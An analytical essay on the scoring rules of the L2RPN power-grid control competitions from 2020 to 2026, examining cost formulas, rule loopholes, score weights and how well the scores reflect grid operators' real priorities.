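In the NeurIPS track, the reference agent couldn't reconnect a line while the opponent was attacking it and had no way to relieve the other lines. If the do-nothing agent fails after 200 steps, 10.76 points correspond to about 20 more hours of operation.

KAIST's agent had already used the rule in the WCCI competition, and most later entries adopted it. These better agents might have lost far more than 10.76 points if they had left lines disconnected, so that figure doesn't measure the rule's value to them.

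### The unclaimed 20 points

Marot and colleagues report that no one in the NeurIPS competition won the 20 points for cutting energy losses. They wonder whether the task was too hard or the incentive too weak. The scoring scale may also have contributed, because agents lost these points when they redispatched.

According to the rules, a 20% cut in losses was probably out of reach in most scenarios, but a team could win a point for each percent it saved. Some evidence suggests that agents could influence losses. Omnes and colleagues attributed State Grid's top score on the WCCI scenarios to lower losses. *Winning the L2RPN Challenge*, a 2021 paper by Yoon, Hong and colleagues on the KAIST team, reports that the team's agent operated the grid more efficiently than its competitors in every WCCI test scenario. Both teams had included losses in their training rewards.

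Even so, KAIST's agent finished every WCCI test scenario and averaged only 75.72. The competition allowed only topology actions, so the agent had no redispatching costs. If the scale worked as in the running example, higher losses can't explain why it fell 4.28 points short of 80 either, because they would have had to be almost six times the reference agent's. A more likely explanation is that the do-nothing agent also survived in some scenarios. With one such scenario among 20, an agent that finishes everything at the reference cost averages 76. If that is what happened, the most efficient agent in that competition didn't save enough to offset even one such scenario.

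Small cuts in losses could change an agent's rank. An agent that finished 13 of the 24 weeks and saved 3% of the losses in each would gain 39 points in total, raising its average over the 24 weeks by 1.6 points. In the adaptability track, saving 1.5% in one finished week would have moved State Grid's agent from third place to second.

But the risk was larger, because an agent that failed halfway through a week it would otherwise have finished lost about 40 points, enough to wipe out all the savings in the example. A layout with low losses could still leave one line nearly full, and the opponent might attack at any time. Baidu's agent averaged 59 points in the robustness track, so it had more to gain from finishing more weeks than from any plausible saving on losses.

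In the running example, an agent that redispatches 100 MW for one day and cuts the week's losses by 10% earns only 0.09 points instead of 10. This scale probably made reducing losses pointless for many teams in the robustness track during their hard weeks, but not in weeks without redispatching. It doesn't explain why Baidu and kunjietang earned no points for reducing losses in the adaptability track, where they apparently used only topology actions.

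The agents' hand-written rules are a more direct cause. An agent that does nothing below 93% loading doesn't look for a better layout during the many hours when the grid is safe. Baidu's and State Grid's agents did act in safe periods, but only to return the grid to its original layout. The theoretical agent that scores 80 also runs the grid in this layout, so an agent that keeps returning to it will have about the same losses and score about 80.

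These rules made sense because the original layout is usually stable. The lack of savings therefore seems to come from teams putting survival first rather than from losses being impossible to reduce. To test this, an agent that finishes a week could use the simulator in quiet hours to find safe layouts with lower losses. The experiment would measure how much the agent saves and how often it then fails.

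### Getting around the waiting times

The clearest documented loophole comes from the WCCI competition. In his July 2020 slides, Marot described a "smart but risky strategy" that combined two tricks. The slide doesn't name the agent, but it comes after a slide with the winner's results, so the agent was probably KAIST's.

The agent disconnected an overloaded line itself before the simulator did so automatically. Under the NeurIPS rules, a line that the simulator disconnects stays out for at least 12 steps (an hour), while a line that the agent disconnects can be reconnected after three steps (15 minutes). By acting early, the agent could get the line back 45 minutes sooner. The risk is presumably that the line's power moves to other lines at once, when the overload might have cleared if the agent had waited a few more minutes.

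This seems a fair use of the rules, and later teams did similar things. According to van der Sar and colleagues, PowRL disconnects a line that has been overloaded for several steps, to prevent permanent damage. The agent that won the 2021 competition tried disconnecting lines only when neither topology changes nor redispatching had helped.

The other trick is harder to defend because it defeats the purpose of the waiting times, which is to limit wear on the equipment. Grid2Op lets an agent disconnect a line either by switching it directly or by changing its connection at the substation on either end. According to Marot's slide, the agent used these different methods to connect and disconnect a line while avoiding the waiting time, apparently operating the same line again sooner than the organizers intended. On a real grid, the equipment would wear out just as fast whichever method the operator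 used.

The current simulator blocks at least the simple version of this trick. Grid2Op's *Rules of the Game* explains that the waiting time depends on what an action does, however the agent specifies it. In one example, an agent disconnects a line through a change at a substation, which starts the waiting time for both the substation and the line. When the agent tries to reconnect the line from the substation at the other end, the simulator rejects the action.

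It isn't clear when RTE closed this gap. Eleven days after the date on Marot's slides, BDonnot announced a new Grid2Op version for the NeurIPS competition and warned that some unusual actions might now have a different meaning. But the reason given on CodaLab for the update was to make actions behave the same way with different power-flow programs. Nobody has published an estimate of how many points the trick earned.

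### What the formula would have allowed

The formula and the test rules allow other ways to gain points, but the winners' papers and the organizers' retrospective don't describe any team using them.

An agent could manipulate the marginal price by shutting down the generator that sets it. Suppose that generator charges $60 per megawatt-hour and produces only 1 MW, and the next most expensive one charges $50. If the agent redispatches the 1 MW to another plant and shuts the generator down, the 20 MW of losses cost $83 per step instead of $100, and the redispatching adds $8. An agent that could do this all week would lower its total cost by 8% and score 88 instead of 80 without saving any electricity. If the generator produced 2 MW, the gain would be zero, so a team would rarely have had the opportunity.

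Agents might also have exploited the fact that the opponent attacked once a day. After an attack, an agent could have run the grid with less spare capacity until midnight, because the next attack would come the following day at the earliest. Baidu's agent was one of the few that used the month, weekday and hour as inputs, so it might have learned this pattern. But the hour also helps to predict consumption, which is a much more ordinary reason to include it.

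### Feedback, secrecy and a double account

The rules also allowed teams to keep tuning their agents to the validation weeks, but any gain from overfitting disappeared in the final run, as it did for UN_aiGridOp.

The strongest teams had a reason to keep their agents out of the contest for open submissions. A team that shared its agent by October 12 could win $400 for one of the five best entries and $200 for one of the five earliest. But competitors could download any shared agent and build on it, and first place in the final ranking was worth $6,000 in money and travel grants. The rules allowed teams to keep their agents private, and Marot and colleagues report that the leading teams didn't want to reveal their best ones. Other teams won the sharing prizes. The best shared agents combined parts of earlier ones, which narrowed the gap to the leaders somewhat.

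The NeurIPS rules prohibited agents from changing the simulated environment in any way, which the organizers would have treated as cheating. The rules also prohibited teams from using multiple accounts. With a second account, a team could have doubled its daily feedback on the validation weeks.

Neither the retrospective nor the competition website mentions an agent that tampered with the simulator. This is fairly good evidence that the prize winners didn't, because they had to publish their code, but it is weaker evidence about the other entrants.

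Marot's slides list a double account for the fourth-placed entrant in the WCCI competition but don't show what the second account was used for. According to the slides, the organizers check the leaderboard and give prizes only to teams that followed the rules and shared their code. The final WCCI leaderboard on L2RPN's *Competitions* page includes only participants who scored above 0 and complied with the rules.

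## The 2022 and 2023 competitions: new prices and a weighted score

In 2022 the organizers let agents use batteries and curtailment and set a price for each. Batteries were the cheapest priced action in the code, but there is little sign that teams chose them for this reason. In 2023 operating cost made up only 60% of the score, with 25% for alerts to a human operator and 15% for the use of renewable energy. Scores on the alerts determined which team topped the leaderboard.

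### Three prices for 50 MW

The 2022 design paper by Serré and colleagues keeps the three kinds of cost from 2020: energy losses, interventions and blackouts. It sets a fixed price for each megawatt-hour that a battery charges or discharges, which is €10 in Grid2Op's code for that year. Prices for curtailment and redispatching follow the marginal price. The code then converts the total cost to points on the 2020 scale.

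Suppose the marginal price is €60 and an agent changes production or battery power by 50 MW for one hour:

- Using a battery costs 50 × €10 = €500.
- Curtailing a wind farm costs 50 × €60 = €3,000.
- Redispatching 50 MW from one plant to another costs 2 × 50 × €60 = €6,000.

Redispatching, however, moves 50 MW of production from one place to another and leaves the total unchanged. If the agent instead curtails 50 MW of wind, another plant has to make up for it, and if a battery supplies 50 MW, some plant has to produce less. RTE's cost function adds up the changes in output at all plants, so it presumably includes the cost of this balancing too.

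Figures from the winning team support this reading. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022) report that an agent with only paid actions curtailed an average of 484 MW and redispatched 504 MW. An agent that could also change the topology curtailed an average of 193 MW and redispatched 203 MW. Each agent's curtailment and redispatching would be this close if nearly all the redispatching replaced curtailed power.

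Batteries also distort the charge for energy losses. The code calculates losses as production minus consumption and leaves the batteries out. When a battery supplies 50 MW, the plants produce 50 MW less for the same consumption, so the calculated losses fall by 50 MW. When a battery charges at 50 MW, the calculated losses rise by the same amount.

The table shows the cost of one hour with these two effects included. The last column uses the 2023 code, which charges battery use at the marginal price, like everything else.

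| Action for one hour | Direct charge, 2022 | Full cost, 2022 | Full cost, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redispatch 50 MW | €6,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Curtail 50 MW, another plant replaces it | €3,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Discharge a battery at 50 MW | €500 | €500 | €3,000 |
| Charge a battery at 50 MW | €500 | €6,500 | €9,000 |
| Charge one battery and discharge another | €1,000 | €1,000 | €6,000 |
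| Curtail 50 MW and replace it from a battery | €3,500 | €500 | €3,000 |

Curtailment is therefore no cheaper than redispatching once another plant has replaced the power. Discharging a battery costs little, but recharging it is expensive unless another battery discharges at the same time. In 2022, using two batteries this way to move 50 MW across the grid cost a sixth as much as redispatching, but it could continue only until one battery was full or the other empty. In 2023, it cost the same as redispatching.

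### Did teams use the cheap batteries?

Choosing the cheapest action hardly affected the score. In the running example for the 2020 scale, each point below 80 is worth about 225,000 in operating costs. An agent that uses a pair of batteries instead of redispatching saves €5,000 per hour, which earns about 0.02 points, or about half a point over a whole day.

The winning agent, from the Austrian company enliteAI, took little account of prices. According to Dorfer and colleagues, it acted when a line was close to its limit and looked for a topology action first. If none was enough, a controller for paid actions looked for the one that reduced the overloads most, whatever it cost, so a battery at €10 had no advantage over a power plant at €60. The paper lists batteries among the possible actions but gives average amounts only for redispatching and curtailment.

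The team tested its agents on 52 weeks with ten random seeds each:

| Agent | Time steps survived | Redispatching (average) | Curtailment (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | 19.2% | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| Topology actions only | 65.3% | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| Paid actions only | 74.5% | 504 MW | 484 MW |
| Both | 82.1% | 203 MW | 193 MW |

Combining both kinds of action cut paid interventions by 60% compared with paid actions alone and kept the grid running longer. This saved money, but the combined agent would have scored higher even without the savings.

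We can check this by comparing it with the agent that used only topology actions. The combined agent paid for 396 MW of interventions per step and survived 16.8 percentage points more of the week. If prices and consumption are constant, this pays off when consumption times β, the blackout factor, is more than about 1,900 MW. The published code has had a β of at least 12 since 2022, so a grid that consumes 160 MW would be enough. This grid must consume far more, since one agent curtailed 484 MW on average. (The 2022 design paper charges for a blackout at the current price and doesn't mention β. Without it, the grid would have to consume 1,900 MW.)

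The organizers' own example agent is the clearest case of one that relied on batteries. Serré and colleagues trained it to use only batteries and curtailment, and added a rule for reconnecting lines. Its training reward was the share of the week it survived, again without prices. It scored 26.80 on the test scenarios. Its main problem was that it tended to change many plants and batteries at once, which often ended the scenario early, so the organizers had to limit the size of its actions. The best version used the learned part only when a line was above 99% of its limit.

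Other leading teams also relied on paid actions. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the second-placed agent combined a brute-force search for topology actions with an optimizer for the paid ones. The third-placed agent, they write, didn't use substation actions, even though these were the actions RTE most wanted teams to explore.

### The 2022 scenarios

Serré and colleagues again chose the hidden scenarios to represent the different problems operators face, and used the same criteria to pick the practice scenarios in the starting kit. The validation phase ran from July 5 to mid-September, and a single final run on new scenarios followed.

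The organizers' example agent shows why the separate test was useful. They compared a single trained agent with a mixture of 14, which simulated the suggestions of all 14 and took the most promising one:

| Version | Validation scenarios | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 22.46 | 26.80 |
| Mixture of 14 | 23.58 | 24.47 |

The mixture scored higher than the single agent in validation but lower in the test, so a team that chose by validation score would have lost 2.3 points. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, which makes them a poor basis for choosing between two agents.

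The winner, enliteAI, scored 70.33 on 52 practice weeks, according to *Maze-RL L2RPN*, the page with its published code. The best topology-only agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* averaged 41.81 on the 2022 test environment. Paid actions probably explain only part of the gap, because the scenarios may differ and enliteAI's final version also checked what would happen if a line failed.

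### How the 2023 score combined three parts

For the Île-de-France competition in 2023, the organizers calculated three separate scores for each scenario and took a weighted average:

score = 0.6 × operation + 0.25 × alerts + 0.15 × renewables

The operation part is the cost of losses, interventions and blackouts, converted to the same scale as in 2020. The alerts part measures how well the agent warns of line failures it might not survive. The renewables part rises as the agent curtails less wind and solar power. The 2021 score in Grid2Op was also weighted, with 70% for operation and 30% for alarms.

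The 2023 code in Grid2Op also sets a minimum for two of the parts. In any one scenario, the alerts part can't fall below -300 or the renewables part below -100. Suppose an agent finishes a week and gets 80 for operation, but has the worst possible alerts and 50 for renewables:

0.6 × 80 + 0.25 × (-300) + 0.15 × 50 = 48 - 75 + 7.5 = -19.5

The agent would have scored higher by operating the grid no better than the do-nothing agent, if its alerts were not very poor. With 0 for operation, 0 for alerts and 50 for renewables, it would get 7.5 points. In the example, the total turns negative once the alerts score falls below -222.

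The weights alone therefore understate how much the alerts can affect the total. If each part can reach 100, the operation part has a range of 200 points and can change the total by 120. The alerts part has a range of 400 points and can change the total by 100, while renewables can change it by only 30. The lowest possible total is -150, so the 2023 score no longer fits the old scale from -100 to 100.

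The example is extreme. The published average alert scores are between 35 and 61, far above the minimum of -300, and whether an agent that finishes the week could score that low depends on the detailed alert rules. The minimum also limits an agent's losses, because once its alert score reaches -300 in a scenario, further bad alerts don't lower it.

Saving energy mattered even less than before. In the published code, cutting losses by 20% earns 4 points, which add only 2.4 points to the 2023 total. An agent could gain slightly more by raising its alert score by 10 points.

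### Checking the weights against the leaderboard

The weights in the code are default settings, which the organizers could have changed for the competition. We can check them with the final results that Artelys, the French company at the top of the leaderboard, published in its white paper:

| Entry | Total | Operation | Renewables | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
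| Second place | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third place | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

For Artelys, 0.6 × 61.52 + 0.25 × 61.13 + 0.15 × 85.10 = 64.96, exactly the published total. The same weights give the other two totals to within 0.01 points. Three results are enough to work out three weights, so this is strong evidence that the organizers used 60%, 25% and 15%. It doesn't confirm the minimums of -300 and -100, because the worst scenario's score can't be worked out from an average.

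A secondary track, Sim2Real, tested agents on a more realistic simulator and left out the alerts. Artelys lists a score of 66.24 for its agent on the main track's simulator under these rules, which matches weights of 80% for operation and 20% for renewables. The score fell to 61.74 on the new simulator and rose to 63.29 after retraining, recovering about a third of the loss. The organizers compared each agent only with itself on this track, so the result did not affect the main ranking.

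### Alerts decided first place

The second-placed agent was slightly better than Artelys's at operating the grid and clearly better at using renewable energy. It lost because of its alerts:

| Part | Second place compared with Artelys | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | +0.41 | +0.25 |
| Renewables | +13.00 | +1.95 |
| Alerts | -12.16 | -3.04 |

If the organizers had given alerts a weight below about 19% and kept the other two parts in the same proportion, the second-placed agent would have won. With the Sim2Real weights, it would have led by 69.16 to 66.24. Teams might have built different agents under different weights, though.

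Operation had the largest weight but contributed the least to the differences between the top three teams' total scores. Their operation scores differed by up to 2.5 points, worth 1.5 points in the total. The differences in renewables were worth up to 2 points and those in alerts up to 3.6. The leading teams had similar methods for running the grid, so they could gain more from the new parts of the score.

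The article *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* shows a similar pattern. It compares three versions of one agent on 208 weeks of 2023 data. The versions differ in how they coordinate actions between the grid's three zones:

| Version | Total | Operation | Renewables | Alerts | Weeks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones act independently | 57.65 | 58.93 | 90.14 | 35.07 | 135 |
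| Zones act in order of priority | 61.33 | 61.50 | 88.56 | 44.61 | 150 |
| Whole grid as one zone | 60.80 | 61.29 | 88.65 | 42.94 | 149 |

The version with priorities finished 15 more weeks than the one with independent zones and scored 3.7 points more. Better operation added 1.5 points and better alerts added 2.4, while a lower renewables score subtracted 0.2. An agent that fails less often may send correct alerts more easily, so the operation and alert scores are not independent measures of quality.

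Artelys's lead of 0.85 points may have been partly luck. In tests by Lehna and colleagues on the 24 weeks of 2020, an agent's score varied between runs by about 4.2 points. If individual weeks were equally variable in 2023 and the final test had 208 weeks, the operation part of the score would vary by about 1.4 points. The difference between two agents' total scores would then vary by 1.2 points, even without any variation in the alerts.

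Sources also disagree about who won. Artelys reports first place on the private leaderboard. Van der Sar and colleagues name an agent called LJN-2024 as "the competition" winner in a passage about the 2022 competition and its repeat at Delft, but other teams won both. They may mean the Île-de-France competition, which had a grand prize of up to €500,000, according to Jumelages-Partenariats' *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"* (2023). Both claims could be true if the organizers considered more than the leaderboard when they awarded the prize.

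### How teams responded to the new weights

Most of the Artelys agent's strategy would have suited the 2020 competition too. The agent acted only when it saw or predicted an overload, tried topology actions before paid ones, and returned to the original layout in quiet periods. According to the white paper, one reason for this restraint was to limit operating costs.

The 2022 winner's controller had no preference for avoiding curtailment of renewable energy, and it curtailed large amounts. Later controllers were designed to avoid it. Artelys's optimizer preferred redispatching to curtailment, the system in *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* puts its highest penalty on curtailment, and van der Sar and colleagues report that LJN-2024 also preferred actions that don't limit renewables.

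The new score gave teams a reason to do this. By the calculation above, curtailing 50 MW costs as much as redispatching 50 MW once another plant has replaced the power, but only curtailment lowers the renewables part of the score. The weights may not be the only reason, since the organizers also asked for agents that kept carbon emissions low. LJN-2024 and the multi-agent system may come from the same team.

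The preference didn't guarantee a high score for renewables. Artelys had the lowest renewables score of the top three, at 85.1, while second place had 98.1. If Artelys's agent had also scored 98.1 without losing points elsewhere, its total would have risen to almost 67.

RTE's slides for ICEM (2023), an energy and meteorology conference, describe the challenge as managing overloads to avoid blackouts and sending alerts when an agent needs closer supervision. Those two aims made up 85% of the score, so it made sense to put more work into them.

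### The 2023 scenarios and quiet weeks

According to Artelys, the 832 training weeks covered all months evenly. The 208 weeks in the later tests equal four years of 52 weeks. If the organizers included whole years, the average score reflects performance in an ordinary week better than it did in 2020, when they picked 24 weeks for the problems they contained. The test set would also contain quiet weeks, in which the do-nothing agent survives.

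The results suggest that quiet weeks, which would score 0 under the 2020 rules, no longer did. The best version of the multi-agent system finished 150 of the 208 weeks and scored 61.50 for operation. In the other 58 weeks it survived about 830 steps on average, which might be worth 30 points per week. The finished weeks would then have averaged about 74 points.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues found in tests for the 2026 edition that the do-nothing agent finished a fifth of the weeks. If a fifth of the 208 weeks in the 2023 data had also been quiet and scored 0, the other finished weeks would have needed an average score above 100, which is impossible. So either the 2023 data contained fewer quiet weeks, or the scoring code gave about 80 points for many of them.

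The equality test in the published code makes the second explanation quite plausible. The 2023 scenarios included planned maintenance and attacks on lines, so the do-nothing agent may have survived many weeks with a line out, and the code would have counted those weeks as failures.

### Delft 2023 and the 2026 edition

The smaller Delft competition of 2023 didn't adopt the weighted score, as far as its published materials show. The organizers' closing slides for this CodaLab competition name the 2022 environment and describe the score only as "scaled to 100". The competition probably used the 2022 formula, with its low battery price, but the slides don't give prices or weights.

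According to CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023), the competition followed the usual procedure, with a single final run on separate test data. Twelve teams made 410 submissions. BYZ-UCSC won with a score of 58.98. ACT SMART came second, with scores of 54.44 and 52.01, and a team that included two of the researchers behind PowRL came third with 42.44.

All of these are well below the 70.33 that enliteAI's published code reaches on the 2022 practice weeks. The Delft test weeks may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that the 2022 winner would have won again. Running its code on the Delft weeks would have settled this, and the organizers kept the competition open until the end of November for such tests.

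The organizers dropped the alerts for the 2026 edition, leaving a score based 80% on operating cost and 20% on renewable energy, as in the Sim2Real track. Under these weights, the second-placed agent of 2023 would have beaten Artelys by 2.9 points. Total scores from 2026 are therefore not comparable with those from the main 2023 competition, even though the two grids are closely related.

Two other recent competitions grew out of the same work but don't score agents for operating a grid. IRT SystemX's *PowerGrid Dataset* uses the 2023 environment to test models that stand in for the simulator. In the 7K Challenge, which LF Energy announced for September 2026, teams reconstruct the power entering and leaving a 7,000-node model of the French grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) does involve operating a grid, but it is a research benchmark in which several agents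 share control.

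## Whether the scores matched what grid operators want

Since 2020, the scores have rewarded agents for keeping the power on and keeping costs down, both of which operators care about. They don't reward agents for being ready for the next failure, switching rarely or acting in ways a person can follow. The game rules put some limits on switching. They also prevented agents from cutting off a few consumers to save the rest of the grid, which real operators can do as a last resort.

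### The organizers' case

Kelly and colleagues describe the operator's aim as a secure network at the lowest cost. A score in money follows fairly directly from that aim, since operators pay for energy losses and redispatching. The official rules on CodaLab note that these costs can be large, citing an avoidable increase of €1 billion a year in Germany's redispatching costs.

The prices used in scoring also make avoiding blackouts a priority, because a blackout usually costs far more than preventing one. The rules justify this heavy penalty by describing the grid as a critical system in which "safety is paramount".

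The conversion to points made scenarios comparable. Marot and colleagues found the rescaled scores easier to interpret than those of their first competitions and could also use them to compare the two NeurIPS tracks.

I think the scores broadly rank outcomes as an operator would, since an operator would rather pay for redispatching than have a blackout. But the scores depend only on costs and on failures that actually happened.

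The table compares four operating practices with the competitions since 2020:

| Operating practice | Did the score enforce it? | Did the game rules enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within limits after any single failure | No | No, though several editions tested some line failures |
| Limit switching | No | Partly, through waiting times and a limit per step |
| Keep actions understandable | No | No |
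| Disconnect some consumers to save the rest | No | No, losing any consumption ended the scenario |

### Security after a single failure

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) sets the rules for operating transmission grids in the EU. It defines several states of a grid. Leaving out the conditions on frequency and reserves, the first four are:

- **Normal:** The grid is within its limits. It would also be within them after any failure on the operator's list, once the operator had taken remedial actions.
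- **Alert:** The grid is within its limits, but at least one failure on the list would break a limit even after remedial actions.
- **Emergency:** The grid is already outside a limit.
- **Blackout:** More than half of the demand in the operator's area is lost, or the whole area has had no voltage for at least three minutes.

Operators must try to keep the grid in the normal state. At least every 15 minutes, which is three time steps in L2RPN, they have to simulate the failures on their list to find out which state the grid is in.

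The 2020 score does not distinguish between the first three states. An agent could spend the whole week in the alert state and still get 80 points.

The regulation takes into account what the operator could do after a failure, so counting every risky layout as a breach would be too strict. The definitions on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also allow temporary overloads that do no physical damage as long as they stay within set limits of time and size. L2RPN similarly gives an agent two or three steps to fix an overload. An agent that reacts fast enough might therefore meet the standard even if a line failure would briefly overload another line.

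The opponent in the robustness track tested whether agents could withstand the loss of a line, but only on a small sample. With one attack a day, an agent that survived all 24 weeks faced 168 attacks, each on one of the same ten lines. An operator who checked the loss of each of the grid's 59 lines every 15 minutes would examine about 950,000 cases over the same period. A real operator would also check the loss of power plants.

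The organizers probably had enough computing time to run such a check. CodaLab lists a speed of 618 steps per second for the fast simulator on this grid, so 950,000 simulations would take about 26 minutes, less than the 30 minutes each agent had for its own run. The check would show only the flows right after each failure, before any remedial action, but that would have been enough to report how often an agent left the grid exposed.

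A strict requirement would have been harder to introduce, at least on the 2022 grid. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* excludes one line, number 93, from its failure analysis because losing it always causes a cascade within three time steps. If that is right, no agent could have met the requirement for this line, and the organizers would have had to change the grid or make an exception.

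### Limits on switching

The scores don't penalize topology actions, but real operators don't treat them as harmless. The European Commission's regulation requires operators to consider the risk of a failure or short circuit caused by a topology change. Switching also wears out equipment, though *RL2Grid*, the 2025 benchmark whose authors include staff of three grid operators, notes some debate about how often each component can be switched safely.

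The 2020 rules limited the rate of switching much more than the total. They allowed one substation change per step, so an agent could make 288 a day if it kept moving between substations. The leading agents made far fewer, but this was because of how their teams designed them rather than the rules.

L2RPN agents may also have earned points with layouts that a real substation couldn't reproduce. According to *RL2Grid*, operators can't connect every piece of equipment to every busbar, and a substation has limits on how many components can be connected. L2RPN agents had no such restrictions.

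### Actions a person can follow

Kelly and colleagues say that operators typically rely on their mental model of the grid and past experience when a problem comes up. This makes an unfamiliar action hard to accept, even if it works. But RTE started the competitions partly to find topology actions that people overlook, so some good entries were bound to be hard for operators to understand. Marot and colleagues describe the moves of Baidu's winning agent as seemingly superhuman.

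This matters more because Marot and colleagues envision an assistant that works with human operators, rather than an agent that runs the grid alone. An operator would have to decide within minutes whether to trust a suggestion, and the score doesn't measure how easy that is.

Agents were asked to warn a human about possible trouble, through alarms in 2021 and alerts in 2023, but not to explain their actions. Researchers can study the winners' published code afterward, but the code wouldn't help an operator much during an overload, especially when a neural network with millions of parameters chose the action.

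### Cutting off some consumers to save the rest

The European Commission's regulation lists disconnecting some consumers among the remedial actions European operators may take to protect the grid. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), which covers emergencies, also requires a scheme that automatically disconnects demand when the grid's frequency falls too low, a sign that production isn't keeping up with consumption.

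L2RPN treats cutting off some consumers as total failure. Suppose a grid consumes 3,000 MW and, one day before the scenario ends, an operator could prevent a collapse by cutting off 30 MW for an hour. Consumers would go without 30 MWh. In the competition, losing those 30 MW ends the scenario, and the agent is penalized for the whole grid's consumption over the remaining day, or 72,000 MWh.

The ban on disconnecting consumers keeps agents from resolving every difficult overload that way. A high price per megawatt-hour could have done the same, and the score already included one through the blackout factor β. The ban also affected the results, since the organizers said that two of the unfinished weeks in 2020 probably required tools like disconnecting consumers.

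The Grid Optimization Competition in the United States, run by the government's energy research agency ARPA-E, instead charges for violations according to their size, so a plan that leaves 30 MW unserved is charged for 30 MW. For Challenge 1, ARPA-E (2018) added up the cost of production and penalties for imbalances and overloads, both in the intact grid and after each failure on a list. The penalty prices came from real electricity markets and could rise for larger violations. For Challenge 2, ARPA-E (2020) added the cost of redispatching after a failure, and for Challenge 3, ARPA-E (2022) counted the worst failure separately as well as the average over all of them. Unlike L2RPN's scores, these include both security after a failure and partial loss of supply. But *RL2Grid* describes the competition as geared more toward planning than toward decisions made one after another. Entrants compute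 a plan from given data, so the competition doesn't test how a program reacts when an unexpected failure starts to spread.

### Can a blackout pay?

In the 2022 competition, an agent that completes a scenario almost always scores better than one that fails, even if the failed agent's actions were cheaper. Serré and colleagues write in their design paper for the competition that this is always the case, but there are exceptions.

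RTE's published scoring code has no bonus for finishing, so whether the claim holds depends on the prices.

Suppose a grid consumes 3,000 MW all week, the price is constant and β is 12, as it can be in the code since 2022. Agent A redispatches 100 MW for the entire week and finishes. Agent B never redispatches and has a blackout shortly before the end. Their losses are the same until then. We can express both costs as an amount of energy at the market price:

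- Agent A pays for 2 × 100 MW × 168 hours = 33,600 MWh.
- Agent B pays for 12 × 3,000 MW = 36,000 MWh per hour of blackout.

33,600 / 36,000 is 0.93 hours, so agent B gets the higher score if its blackout comes in roughly the last 56 minutes. For a week-long scenario, the general formula is:

hours before the end = 168 × 2 × redispatched power / (β × consumption)

The result is quite sensitive to β and to how long agent A redispatches:

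| β | Agent A redispatches 100 MW for | A blackout costs less if it comes in the last |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | One day | 8 minutes |
| 12 | The whole week | 56 minutes |
| 2 | The whole week | 5.6 hours |
| 1 | The whole week | 11.2 hours |

The last row is a problem for Serré and colleagues because their written formula is equivalent to setting β to 1. Their claim is further from the truth under that formula than under the published code.

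The amount of redispatching is also plausible. If the 2022 winner's agent redispatched as much all week as it did on average in the team's tests, its paid interventions would cost about twice as much as agent A's. With a β of 12, the 56 minutes would become almost two hours.

Still, the exception is narrow. Agent B got through more than 99% of the week without redispatching, so most of what agent A spent on redispatching was probably unnecessary. If an agent could have prevented the blackout by redispatching 100 MW for the last hour, it would have paid for only 200 MWh and scored better than both agents.

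An agent in this example also can't gain by letting the grid fail on purpose. Late in the week, another hour of redispatching adds 200 MWh to agent A's total cost, while an hour of blackout adds 36,000 MWh. Agent A would have to redispatch more than 18,000 MW, six times the grid's consumption, for a blackout to add less.

The difference in points is small too. If losses are 60 MW and the do-nothing agent fails after 200 steps, agent A scores about 79.5 and agent B scores at most 79.96, if its blackout comes at the last step. This gain of less than half a point adds about 0.02 points to an average over 24 weeks. With a β of 1, the gain could reach 6 points in one week and 0.25 points in the average, which is enough to change a close ranking.

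An operator would hardly consider a blackout of the whole grid better than an expensive week, no matter when the blackout happened. The score can rank the blackout higher because the penalty covers only the time from the blackout to the end of the scenario, and the organizers chose that end for convenience. They could have made every blackout score worse than a completed week by adding a fixed penalty larger than any plausible operating cost for a week.

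### How the leading 2020 agents switched

Marot and colleagues compared the substation changes of the top three agents in the NeurIPS 2020 robustness track. A sequence here means changes in consecutive time steps, without a pause:

| Agent | Score | Substation changes | Substations used | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59.26 | 299 | 18 | 6 |
| Huawei | 46.89 | 173 | 20 | 5 |
| State Grid of China | 44.62 | 296 | 16 | 15 |

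Huawei's agent scored slightly higher than State Grid's, by 2.3 points, and made about 40% fewer substation changes. An operator worried about wear or short circuits might care more about the number of changes than the difference in score. The comparison is rough because the counts aren't adjusted for how long each agent survived, and an agent that survives longer has more time to act.

The agents also grouped their actions differently. More than 80% of the sequences by Huawei's agent had only one change. Over 20% of those by Baidu's agent had two or three. State Grid's agent tended to make long sequences, with up to 15 changes at up to seven substations.

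At one change per five-minute step, a sequence of 15 changes takes more than an hour. An operator supervising the agent would face a new layout at every step, and each one would have to be safe, not just the final one. EU rules require operators to check for dangerous failures at least every 15 minutes. If the operator checked only that often, the agent could change three substations between checks.

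Marot and colleagues suggest that operators might prefer the style of Baidu's agent, which used a moderate number of substations in medium-length sequences. Several of them work for grid operators, so their opinion is some evidence. But they don't explain it or report asking the operators who would work with such an agent. I could also imagine operators preferring Huawei's style, since a single change is easier to check than several in a row. The best way to find out would be to show operators recordings of all three agents without the scores.

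Operators would probably also like the habit, common to all three agents, of mostly leaving a safe grid alone.

### What RL2Grid measures

*RL2Grid* involved people from RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz. Its main measure is the share of a month that an agent keeps the grid running, which is simpler than the L2RPN score and uses no prices or reference agents. Costs appear only in the training reward, together with survival and line loading.

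In some ways, scoring by survival rate is further from what operators want, because an agent that redispatches constantly can get the same score as one that never does. But a survival rate is easy to interpret, and it doesn't depend on β or on when the do-nothing agent fails.

The benchmark also includes versions of its tasks that limit two kinds of violation. One is any time step in which the grid can't meet demand or splits into separate parts. Since either event ends the scenario, counting these steps adds little information beyond the survival rate.

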